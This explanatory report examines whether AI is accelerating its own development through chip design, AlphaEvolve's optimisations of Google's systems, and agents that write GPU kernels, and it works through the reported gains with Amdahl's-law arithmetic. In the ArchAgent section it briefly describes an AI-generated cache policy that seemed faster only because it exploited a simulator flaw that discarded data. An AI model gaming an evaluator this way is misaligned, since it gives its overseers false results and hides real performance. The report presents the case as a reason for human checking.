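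The evidence from public designs favours the critics. Google's use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts were good enough for valuable chips, and Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust it. But AlphaChip adds to a feedback loop only to the extent that its layouts are better than the ones Google would otherwise have used. If a good annealing program or commercial tool would have done about as well, AlphaChip adds little.

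### Commercial tools and AI architects

Most chip companies buy their design software from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens, which all added machine learning to their products in the early 2020s. These tools typically start with a finished circuit and search for better settings and layouts within limits that engineers choose. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that by 2024 Cadence and Synopsys each said customers had completed hundreds of designs with these tools. Synopsys reports that its program DSO.ai has cut power use by up to 25 per cent and more than tripled productivity for some customers. These are the company's own figures for its best results, and the typical gain could be much smaller.

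Newer products can run a sequence of tools and use the results to choose what to try next. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists two from that year, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and a toolkit in Siemens's Questa One. Markov is hopeful about this kind of work and thinks AI can help, for example, by spotting runs that are bound to fail or by turning an engineer's written notes into an exact specification, a job that now takes hours instead of days.

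Researchers have also begun to use AI to design the architecture itself. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 a simulated accelerator with 15 adjustable features, such as memory size. The agent had to make nine matrix multiplications run as fast as possible within a fixed chip area. Its best design was 5.4 per cent faster than a simulated Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip.

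Sharan and colleagues also tested whether the agent was using knowledge about chips by replacing the feature names with labels such as x₀ and x₁ in some runs. The agent still tied with the H200 in its best run, but its designs were slower on average and it needed over three times as many simulations. Knowledge therefore made the search more efficient, though a second agent that criticised the first one's choices made up most of the difference. There were only five or six runs of each kind, and a chip specialised for nine operations should beat the H200, which has to handle far more.

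ArchAgent, built by researchers including a group at the University of California, Berkeley, designs the rules that decide which data a processor keeps in its cache, a small store of fast memory. It uses Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs. AlphaEvolve has also suggested a change to a circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. In two days, ArchAgent found a rule that improved on the previous best by 5.3 per cent in simulations of Google's workloads. On an older set of tests that researchers had studied heavily, it took 18 days to find a 0.9 per cent improvement.

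A start-up called Architect Labs says its AI designed nearly all of an accelerator named Redwood in under two weeks, after two people wrote the specification. Redwood exists only on a reprogrammable test chip. The company projects that a manufactured version would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer.

### OpenAI's chip and its work with AMD

OpenAI has used general-purpose models in a similar way. Its first chip, Jalapeño, is an accelerator for running trained models. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had helped improve the chip's circuits, beginning with o3-mini in early 2025.

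The models rewrote arithmetic circuits and changed how the chip divides a calculation between clock ticks. One new multiplier used about 15 per cent less area and finished in one tick instead of two. OpenAI's team estimates that the changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10 per cent in the matrix unit, which multiplies tables of numbers.

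At a conference a few months earlier, OpenAI had given a saving of 10 per cent for the matrix unit but 8 per cent for the SIMD, or vector, unit. It also reported improvements of 10 to 56 per cent in individual circuits. OpenAI does not explain the difference between 8 and 13 per cent, which might come from measuring area differently. The much larger figures for single circuits show how a gain shrinks when measured over more of the chip.

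It shrinks again over the whole chip. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard cells in the vector unit fill 10 per cent of the chip and those in the matrix unit fill 30 per cent. The total saving would then be

0.10 × 13% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.3%

OpenAI has not published such a total. Its engineers could use the free space for more arithmetic circuits, but these would not help much if the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

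OpenAI says its engineers have proven the new circuits in finished Jalapeño chips, which is strong evidence that the circuits work. It does not confirm how large the saving is, because that depends on what the engineers would have designed without the models.

OpenAI also claims PPA gains of up to 14 per cent on circuit designs for AMD's flagship graphics chip, over versions that engineers had already heavily optimised. The model rewrote the RTL and used Synopsys tools to check that each block still behaved the same way. According to OpenAI, this was about a year of ordinary progress in under five months, and AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture. OpenAI also says AMD verified gains of less than 10 per cent on important blocks of its next flagship processor.

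"Up to 14 per cent" describes the best result, and it is unclear from the claim whether the figure refers to power, performance, area or some combination. Both sets of AMD figures come from OpenAI, as does the statement about AMD's verification. The figures concern parts of chips, and customers can't yet buy a graphics card and measure the difference.

### The test on two RISC-V cores

OpenAI compared its models on two small open-source RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model received the processor's RTL and tried to make the processor execute more instructions per second. In the other, the model designed a processor from written requirements.

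A design scored zero if it failed a check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. For other designs, OpenAI multiplied the number of instructions completed per clock tick, measured on programs the model had not seen, by an estimate of the design's maximum clock speed. This prevents a model from scoring well by doing more per tick but making each tick much longer. A design that completes 20 per cent more instructions per tick but runs on a clock 25 per cent slower scores 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times as much as before. A score of 1.0 stood for the best result any run achieved on that processor.

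The full test included 9,881 scored runs. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both processors, with about 112,000 tokens per run. All five models did better when they started from written requirements than when they tried to improve existing RTL.

OpenAI is cautious about that last result because a model that started from requirements could leave out features of the original processor, such as extra instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. OpenAI says the test would be closer to real chip design if it required those features, set a tighter limit on area and checked timing after physical design. The current limit allows a processor 16 times as large, which few companies would accept in exchange for more speed. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for showing whether they could design a commercial processor.

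OpenAI and Synopsys plan to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use Synopsys's design software the way expert engineers do. The software can check the model's work during and after training. A model could learn a great deal from these checks, but only about qualities the software can measure.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

Jalapeño gives some idea of how much time AI can save. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that his team went from the first RTL to tape-out in nine months, compared with 18 to 24 months in the past. AI may account for only part of the time saved, because Ho also credits a very talented team and says the engineers avoided difficult technologies such as chip stacking. Some of the design work also continued after the first tape-out, since a later revision did up to 25 per cent more work per watt than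 the original.

The chips began to come online in May 2026. If RTL work began around the time OpenAI started using o3-mini, in early 2025, tape-out came towards the end of that year, and manufacture and packaging took about six months. (Ho is quoted as saying that the work began in November 2025, but this doesn't fit a nine-month design and chips in May. It fits the tape-out better.)

The table combines these figures with two rough assumptions, one for the time needed to plan the chip and one for the time needed to test it, write its software and install it in large numbers:

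| Stage | Before | With Jalapeño's design speed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture (assumed) | 4 months | 4 months |
| First RTL to tape-out (reported) | 21 months | 9 months |
| Manufacture and packaging (inferred) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Testing, software and installation (assumed) | 9 months | 9 months |
| Total | 40 months | 28 months |

Design becomes more than twice as fast, but the whole cycle shortens by only 30 per cent, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Even if RTL and layout took no time, the cycle would still last 19 months. AI can also speed up some other stages, and OpenAI's models helped write Jalapeño's kernels, but a factory still has to build each chip layer by layer.

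The real cycle may well be longer than my estimate of 28 months. Google taped out Trillium in October 2022 and made it generally available to cloud customers 26 months later, in December 2024, although its own teams may have used it sooner. My estimate also ends when the chips are in service, and developers then need more time to build a better model with the extra computing power.

Companies can release chips more often than this because they work on several generations at once. Google's three TPU tape-outs were about 13 months apart. But by the time one generation reaches data centres, engineers have usually finished much of the next, so models that run on the new chip can help only with generations after that. Long cycles also force engineers to optimise chips for models that don't exist yet, which *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) gives as a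 reason to speed up design.

A company might not tape out a new chip every nine months even if it could. Ho doubts that OpenAI will, because manufacturing technology doesn't advance that quickly and a 2 per cent improvement isn't worth replacing a fleet of chips. Companies therefore have to accumulate small improvements until together they justify a new generation.

Language models improve much faster than this. OpenAI started on Jalapeño with o3-mini and had moved through several generations of models by the time the chips worked. Those models helped improve the chip but were developed before it existed, so it could not have contributed to them. Jalapeño's successor was approaching tape-out within months of the first chips coming online, so Jalapeño can have played little part in its design either.

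## AlphaEvolve and Google's own computing systems

Engineers can put a faster program into use within days, but a better circuit can't be used until the next chip is made. Google has sped up some of its own AI work with programs improved by AlphaEvolve, a system that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, to rewrite a program repeatedly, and an automatic test to pick the best versions. One of the programs it has improved helps to train Gemini.

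### How the search works

The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The program can be crude as long as it runs. The evaluator takes a candidate program and returns one or more scores, with higher scores being better. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs that may suggest ideas.
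2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as research papers.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent. Each change consists of a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with.
4. The system makes the replacements, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The system stores promising children in the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

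Many of these steps run in parallel. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced ideas quickly, and the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Users can also arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that poor candidates fail early and use little computing time. FunSearch, Google's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, so testing each one can take around 100 hours of computing.

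If AlphaEvolve always chose the top-scoring program as a parent, it could spend all its time refining a design with little room for improvement. Its database draws on two older methods that prevent this. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program with a new idea can survive beside a longer one that scores higher. Island models divide the programs into groups that develop largely separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, describes a set-up that returns only correct programs with top scores to the database.

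Novikov and colleagues do not give their settings for choosing parents, but *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports settings for OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. For one task, OpenEvolve kept 30 programs on two islands, with an archive of 15 of the best. Its "exploitation ratio" was 0.7, so it usually built on programs that had already done well.

People still have to turn a goal into something the evaluator can score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions of mathematical problems. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but outside mathematicians had suggested many of those problems and advised on how to formulate them.

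### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs, on two mathematical tasks. One was to find ways of multiplying small matrices with fewer individual multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Part removed | What the weaker version did | Task |
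|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the language model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Left background about the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Prompt evolution | Stopped the language model from improving its own instructions | Matrices |
| Whole-file changes | Changed only the function that measures error | Matrices |
| Larger language model | Used one small model for every proposal | Matrices |

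With the same computing budget, the full system did better on average over three runs than every weaker version. Novikov and colleagues call each part's contribution significant, but they present the results as curves without stating the size of each gain. The result for the small model matters most for a feedback loop, because it suggests that AlphaEvolve would improve if Gemini did.

None of these ablations used a task from Google's data centres, and none compared AlphaEvolve with a fundamentally different search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which resembles the success of random search against trained controllers in neural architecture search. Much of what an elaborate search achieves may be due to a well-posed problem and a good evaluator.

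### Google's production results

Novikov and colleagues report four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's computing systems:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | The rule Google was using | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average |
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications | A rule written by expert engineers | 23% faster kernel on average |
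| Attention kernel on GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster kernel |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | A circuit already optimised by engineers | Fewer unnecessary bits, with no figure for area or power |

The first change is to Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine strands resources when, for example, it runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each available machine a score:

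score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms make the score higher when these shares are similar. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. If one machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. If another has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, m is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Other things being equal, Borg would choose the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 2 processors and 72 gigabytes free, and later jobs might not be able to use all that memory with so few processors.

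Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, then introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulated gain. The rule recovers about seven machines' worth of capacity for every 1,000 machines. Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of this capacity went to AI, and the rule covers only processors and memory, so the figure could overstate or understate the benefit to model training.

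The rule is also simple enough for engineers to read and debug. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for that reason and because it performed better.

### From a 23 per cent gain to a 1 per cent gain

The second result affects Gemini's training directly. A chip's fast memory is too small to hold the large matrices used in training, so a kernel divides them into tiles and works on a few at a time. To multiply two square matrices that are each 4,096 numbers wide, a chip using square tiles 128 numbers wide has to fetch each input number 32 times. Tiles 256 numbers wide reduce that to 16, but they may not fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the chip, the shapes of the matrices and the kernel's other work.

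AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would choose good tile sizes for many shapes. Google collected the shapes that users of its kernel needed, used half in the search and kept the other half for the final test. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. With the best rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Google put that rule into use. According to Novikov and colleagues, the search replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's announcement gives the human effort as weeks.

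Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent. Amdahl's law explains the difference, and it also allows an estimate of how much of the training time this kernel used. If "23 per cent faster" means a speed-up factor of 1.23, the kernel now takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7 per cent. Let p be the kernel's original share of the total training time. Then

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

p = 0.01/0.187 ≈ 0.053

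The kernel therefore took about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time. In a training run that originally lasted 100 days, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days afterwards, shortening the run to 99 days. Eliminating the kernel's remaining running time would save only another 4.3 days. If AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23 per cent faster again, the saving would be about 0.8 days, and a third improvement of the same size would save 0.7 days.

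The estimate is rough. If Google rounded its 1 per cent figure from a value between 0.5 and 1.5, the kernel's original share could be from 2.7 to 8 per cent. If "23 per cent" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 per cent, the share would be 4.3 per cent. The estimate also assumes that time saved in the kernel shortens training by the same amount. When chips exchange data while they calculate, they may spend some of the saved time waiting for the exchange to finish, and the kernel's real share would then be larger.

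A saving of 1 per cent is still valuable in a very large training run. But further savings must come mainly from the other 95 per cent of the work, which includes many kernels that language models can also rewrite.

### Attention and the TPU circuit

The third result was faster code for running a heavily used trained model on GPUs. Google's compiler translates the model's code into detailed instructions for the chip, and AlphaEvolve edited these instructions directly. It made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, 32 per cent faster, and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs 15 per cent faster. The evaluator compared each candidate's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

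Novikov and colleagues do not say how much faster the whole model ran. If the attention kernel had taken a fifth of the total running time, for example, making it 1.32 times as fast would have cut that total by about 5 per cent. The result also covers only one configuration, so other models might gain less.

The TPU circuit is the weakest of the four results. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in a forthcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary synthesis software, which runs later in the design process, independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been about as good without AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which offers the system to Google's customers, describes the result more strongly, saying that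 AlphaEvolve sped up the design of the next TPUs.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, says that AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for TPU design by May 2026. In it, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a counterintuitive circuit that Google built into its next generation of TPUs. The account gives no measurements for this circuit and does not say whether it is the one from 2025.

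The same account reports that Spanner, Google's database system, now writes 20 per cent less data to storage for each request, and that new compiler strategies cut the storage space software needs by nearly 9 per cent. It also reports that two outside customers sped up their models. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the scientific software company Schrödinger made models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast.

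These customers' gains are far larger than the 1 per cent for Gemini, perhaps because their engineers had done less to optimise the original code. Google DeepMind does not describe the methods or the starting points, so we can't tell from the figures how much a well-optimised system would gain. The account also gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

### ArchAgent

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 models to write new cache replacement policies, which decide what to discard when the cache is full. The evaluator ran each policy in ChampSim, a public simulator, and measured how many instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

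They measured each policy against a simple one called LRU, which discards whatever has gone unused for longest. These are the results for processors that also fetch data in advance:

| Workloads | Best earlier policy, gain over LRU | ArchAgent, gain over LRU | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC 2006, one processor core | 7.0% | 8.0% | 18 days |
| Google's workloads, four cores | 2.9% | 8.2% | 2 days |

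Human designers had left more room for improvement on Google's workloads, where the lead was 5.3 percentage points. Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on SPEC 2006, was 9.5 per cent slower than LRU on these workloads. The final test also used longer runs of the same 11 workloads that had guided the search, so it does not show how the policy would do on new ones. On SPEC 2006, an older and heavily studied set of tests, the gain was similar to the margins by which earlier human designs had won.

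Gupta and colleagues asked the designers of earlier policies how long their work had taken, and concluded that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times faster than people had. The 18 days cover only the search. People still had to check by hand that the winning policy could work in real hardware, and run further tests to find out which of its parts mattered.

One early result shows why such checks are necessary. A candidate appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 per cent, but it did so by exploiting a flaw in ChampSim. The simulator did not support sending certain writes past the cache, and when a policy did this anyway, the data was lost. The processor looked faster because it had less work to do. ChampSim included a check against this, but the compiler removed it when the researchers switched on the settings that made the simulator run quickly.

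*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ArchAgent, designs prefetchers, the circuits that predict which data a program will need next and fetch it early. It had to design one for each of three levels of cache, and a single evaluation could take 12 hours or more. The original ArchAgent made little progress when it changed all three at once. The new version improved one level at a time, then adjusted them together. Each candidate also had to include a function that reported how much storage its design needed, so the system could reject designs over the limit. Because a language model wrote that function, the researchers checked the final design's size by hand.

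Within two months, the search found a design that beat the baseline by 3.8 per cent on a separate set of test workloads. It beat BertiGO, the human design that won a 2026 competition under the same rules, by only 0.3 per cent. On a single core with limited access to main memory, the new design beat the baseline by 4.6 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for BertiGO. The new design gained little with several cores, because multi-core simulations were too slow to use until the last stage of the search.

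Both versions of ArchAgent improved ordinary processors, which support AI systems but do little of the arithmetic involved in training large models. All the results come from simulation. Google DeepMind's first-year account lists the cache policies among its improvements to AI infrastructure, but Gupta and colleagues do not report using them in a working chip.

### How far the loop closes

The tiling rule is part of a feedback loop. Gemini models proposed the change, an evaluator selected it, engineers deployed it, and it reduced Gemini's training time. The search has also used newer Gemini models, with Gemini 2.0 in the first AlphaEvolve experiments and Gemini 2.5 in ArchAgent.

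To complete the loop, the time saved would have to make a later Gemini model better, and that model would have to find another improvement to its successor's training. Google has not published measurements of either step. The time saved probably improves the later model very little. If Google used it for more training, each model would get about 1 per cent more computing power. If errors fell with the tenth root of computing power, again purely for illustration, the extra power would reduce them by about 0.1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 may well have made AlphaEvolve more capable, but almost all of Gemini 2.5's improvement over Gemini 2.0 must then have come from other changes.

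The search also uses computing power. If testing each of several thousand candidates took 100 computing hours, one search could use hundreds of thousands of hours, although timing a kernel normally takes far less. Novikov and colleagues do not report how much computing the kernel search used, so the net saving is unknown, but over many training runs a good rule can save more computing than it took to find.

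Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that one round of feedback takes months. They suggest that future work could close the loop in a second way, by training the next Gemini model on AlphaEvolve's discoveries. The model might then propose better changes from the start.

In a September 2026 podcast, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind made the broader but less precise claim that AI was already helping the company build better AI, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. He pointed to new versions of Gemini arriving only weeks apart. Frequent releases may reflect faster research, but a company can also release more often by hiring more people or making each update smaller.

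### What outsiders have reproduced

Google is the only source for all four production results in the 2025 paper, including the 0.7, 23, 1 and 32 per cent figures. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without Google's job records, its version of the kernel and Gemini's training code. The first-year account also gives no independent confirmation of the gains it reports, including those of Google's customers. Google has good reason to measure its own costs accurately, but it also sells AlphaEvolve and chooses which results to publish.

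The mathematical results are much easier to check. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than with Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google published the procedure, so anyone can confirm the arithmetic. This result is separate from the faster Gemini kernel, which does the same multiplications as before but divides them up differently.

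Other programmers have built open versions of the search, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another and tests it on problems from AlphaEvolve's benchmark. Its developers could run OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under the same settings and budget as CodeEvolve, but they had to rely on published scores for AlphaEvolve because its code is secret. Their comparison therefore can't show whether AlphaEvolve searches more efficiently than the open versions. They also report that ThetaEvolve, which uses models with downloadable weights, can produce state-of-the-art solutions to some of the problems.

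Open systems can therefore reach the state of the art on some of the public problems, but they have not reproduced the savings in Google's data centres. Another company could test the method on its own job scheduler or training kernels and publish the times before and after. Its gains might differ from Google's, since they would depend on how good its existing code was and how much of its computing time that code used.

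## Models that write the low-level code AI runs on

AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent improvement was for one kernel on one kind of chip, while a large company may need thousands of kernels. A kernel that is fast on one chip can be slow on another, and few programmers know how to write fast ones. General-purpose language models can now write kernels for many operations, and developers have built specialised systems around these models.

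### Why the same calculation can run at different speeds

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. If it can do both at once, a kernel takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(calculations ÷ calculating speed, data moved ÷ memory speed)

*RoofLang* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule to simulate AI systems. It puts the Nvidia H200's peak speed at 989 trillion calculations per second in a common 16-bit format, and its memory speed at 4.8 trillion bytes per second.

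Take the earlier example of multiplying two square matrices, each 4,096 numbers wide. It requires about 137 billion calculations, which take 0.14 milliseconds at the H200's peak speed. The time spent on memory depends on the tile width:

| Tile width | Fetches of each input number | Data fetched | Memory time | Kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tiling) | 4,096 | 275 GB | 57 ms | 57 ms |
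| 128 | 32 | 2.1 GB | 0.45 ms | 0.45 ms |
| 256 | 16 | 1.1 GB | 0.22 ms | 0.22 ms |
| 512 | 8 | 0.5 GB | 0.11 ms | 0.14 ms |

All four kernels do the same arithmetic, but the slowest takes about 400 times as long as the fastest. With the widest tiles, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so even wider tiles would not help. The example leaves out the chip's caches, which would narrow the gap, and uses peak speeds, which real kernels do not reach.

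Programmers can also make code run faster by fusing several steps into one kernel. Suppose a model has to add a constant to each of 1.2 billion numbers, replace the negative results with zero, and multiply everything by 2. At two bytes each, the numbers take up 2.4 GB, so the H200 needs half a millisecond to read them and another half a millisecond to write them back. Three separate kernels take 3 milliseconds because each one reads and writes all the numbers. A fused kernel keeps the intermediate results on the chip and takes 1 millisecond. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond either way.

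Finding such improvements can take experts years. FlashAttention, which combines tiling and fusion, appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer. A version adapted to Nvidia's Hopper chips came two years after the chips' release, according to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

### Writing, testing and revising

Most kernel-writing systems give a language model a working program and ask for a faster one, in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's:

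1. The model reads the original program, usually written in PyTorch, and writes a kernel to replace some or all of it.
2. A compiler turns the kernel into instructions for the chip. If this fails, the model receives the error message.
3. A test program runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs match closely enough, the program times both versions. A profiler can also record where the time goes, for example whether the chip is waiting for memory.
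5. The model uses the results to revise the kernel.

A prompt in *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) tells the model to work only on errors until the kernel is correct, then on speed. The profiler helps with speed because running time alone doesn't show what to change. For example, fusion speeds up a kernel limited by memory access but does little for one limited by arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues object that profiling ties the search to existing software, since a profiler can measure only programs that already run. Their agent used a simulator to rearrange a whole system for running language models. It found several designs that improved both total output and response speed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 6 to 50 per cent. These gains are the simulator's predictions, which assume that calculation and communication overlap perfectly.

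### KernelBench

Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench, the standard test of this skill. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete network designs. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs. The main measure, fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the model writes a kernel that is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch and 5 are more than twice as fast, its fast₀ is 60 per cent, its fast₁ 25 per cent and its fast₂ 5 per cent.

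In early 2025, the best single attempts beat PyTorch on 12 per cent of the individual operations, 36 per cent of the sequences and 12 per cent of the complete networks. After several revisions based on error messages and profiling results, these figures rose to 43, 72 and 18 per cent, which raised the total from 54 to 124 of the 250 tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven because the starting figures combine the best scores of two models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1.

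Some of this gain may come from having more attempts. When Ouyang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 no feedback but took the best of 100 attempts, its score on sequences rose from 4 to 37 per cent. But all 100 attempts failed on 34 variants of convolution, so extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success.

Newer models rarely fail in this way. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026 and kept the best of five attempts at each task. Even under stricter tests, GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel for 99 per cent of the single operations and 96 per cent of the complete networks, though making the kernels fast was harder.

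### Speed-ups over different baselines

PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, which is called eager mode. Its compiler, torch.compile, analyzes the whole calculation first and combines steps where it can. Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds in eager mode and 4 after compilation, and a language model writes a kernel that takes 5. The kernel is 2 times as fast as eager PyTorch but 0.8 times as fast as the compiled version, so a company that already uses the compiler would lose time by switching to the kernel.

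No fixed factor converts a speed-up over eager PyTorch into a speed-up over the compiler, because the compiler speeds up some calculations far more than others. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) treats the compiler as the stricter baseline, and models generally beat it less often than they beat eager PyTorch. Yet in Ouyang and colleagues' test of single operations, DeepSeek R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12 per cent of tasks and the compiler on 38 per cent. Compiled programs have a small fixed overhead on each run, which can exceed the time saved when the operation is short.

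A single setting can also change the baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, and PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers at slightly reduced precision, in a format called TF32. The original KernelBench left this setting off. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on, PyTorch became faster, so the average speed of GPT-5.5's unchanged kernels relative to PyTorch fell from 1.67 times to 0.88 times on sequences of operations.

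### Search agents and single attempts

Makora, a company that builds kernel-writing agents, has reported some of the largest gains over a compiler. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, tested its agent MakoraGenerate on 264 tasks from an extended KernelBench, along with ordinary GPT-5 and a version they had trained further on kernels:

| System | Correct | Faster than the compiler | Average speed relative to the compiler |
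|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 43.7% | 14.8% | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-5, one attempt | 77.0% | 21.8% | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-5, three attempts with tools | 91.3% | 27.6% | 0.82 |
| MakoraGenerate | 97.4% | 72.9% | 2.12 |

The last column covers only the kernels that were correct. The gap between 72.9 and 14.8 per cent probably comes much more from search than from the extra training. GPT-5 had one attempt, while MakoraGenerate is a search agent that uses the fine-tuned model to produce batches of candidates, times them, and builds on the best and most varied ones. Fine-tuning added 7 percentage points to the share of tasks on which the kernel beat the compiler, two more attempts with tools added about 6, and the remaining 45 came with the full agent. Tehrani and colleagues do not state the agent's search budget or try ordinary GPT-5 inside it.

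The reward that Tehrani and colleagues used in training helps explain why fine-tuning improved correctness more than speed. An incorrect kernel earned 0, while a correct one that was s times as fast as the compiler's earned

1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s))

Under this formula, a correct kernel gets a reward of 0.43 if it runs at half the compiler's speed, 0.55 at the same speed, and 0.77 at twice the speed. The slowest of these kernels therefore gets more than half the reward of the fastest.

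This training needs a model that can already write some working kernels, because a model that always fails gets no useful signal. Tehrani and colleagues tried smaller open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but these models soon stopped improving. Examples of good kernels are also scarce. One public collection has about 18,000, while another has more than 96 million samples of ordinary Python code. The specialised system therefore depends on abilities that GPT-5 acquired from much broader training.

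*PTXBench* (2026) lists several models that other groups have trained for the same job, including Kevin, which learns over repeated rounds of revision, and CUDA-L1, which uses contrastive reinforcement learning. In that method, the model compares faster and slower kernels for the same task and tries to write a better one.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses an agent called KernelEvolve to write kernels for the models that choose which advertisements people see. The paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the company runs more than 1,500 such models on Nvidia and AMD chips and on its own accelerator, MTIA. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write one kernel for one kind of chip by hand.

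An engineer gives KernelEvolve an operation, a chip and a performance goal. The agent then tries hundreds of candidates, using profiling results to choose its next changes. Public language models were not trained on code for MTIA, so Meta's engineers supply the chip's manuals, and the agent looks up the parts it needs.

Meta reports in *KernelEvolve* (2026) that its agent finishes in hours. On Nvidia chips, the agent raised the number of requests one advertising model could handle by more than 60 per cent, compared with a version that already used torch.compile and Nvidia's libraries. On Meta's own MTIA chips, it raised another model's training speed by more than 25 per cent. Meta does not give the cost of the computing or the language models.

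These gains are much larger than the 1 per cent that one AlphaEvolve kernel saved in Gemini's training. A 25 per cent increase in training speed cuts the time by a fifth, so the replaced kernels must have taken at least a fifth of the original training time. For the 60 per cent gain, they must have taken at least 37.5 per cent of the original running time. The agent worked on kernels that took up a much larger share of the running time than AlphaEvolve's did, and the MTIA kernels may also have been less refined than Google's. Both results come from Meta, and each concerns a single model.

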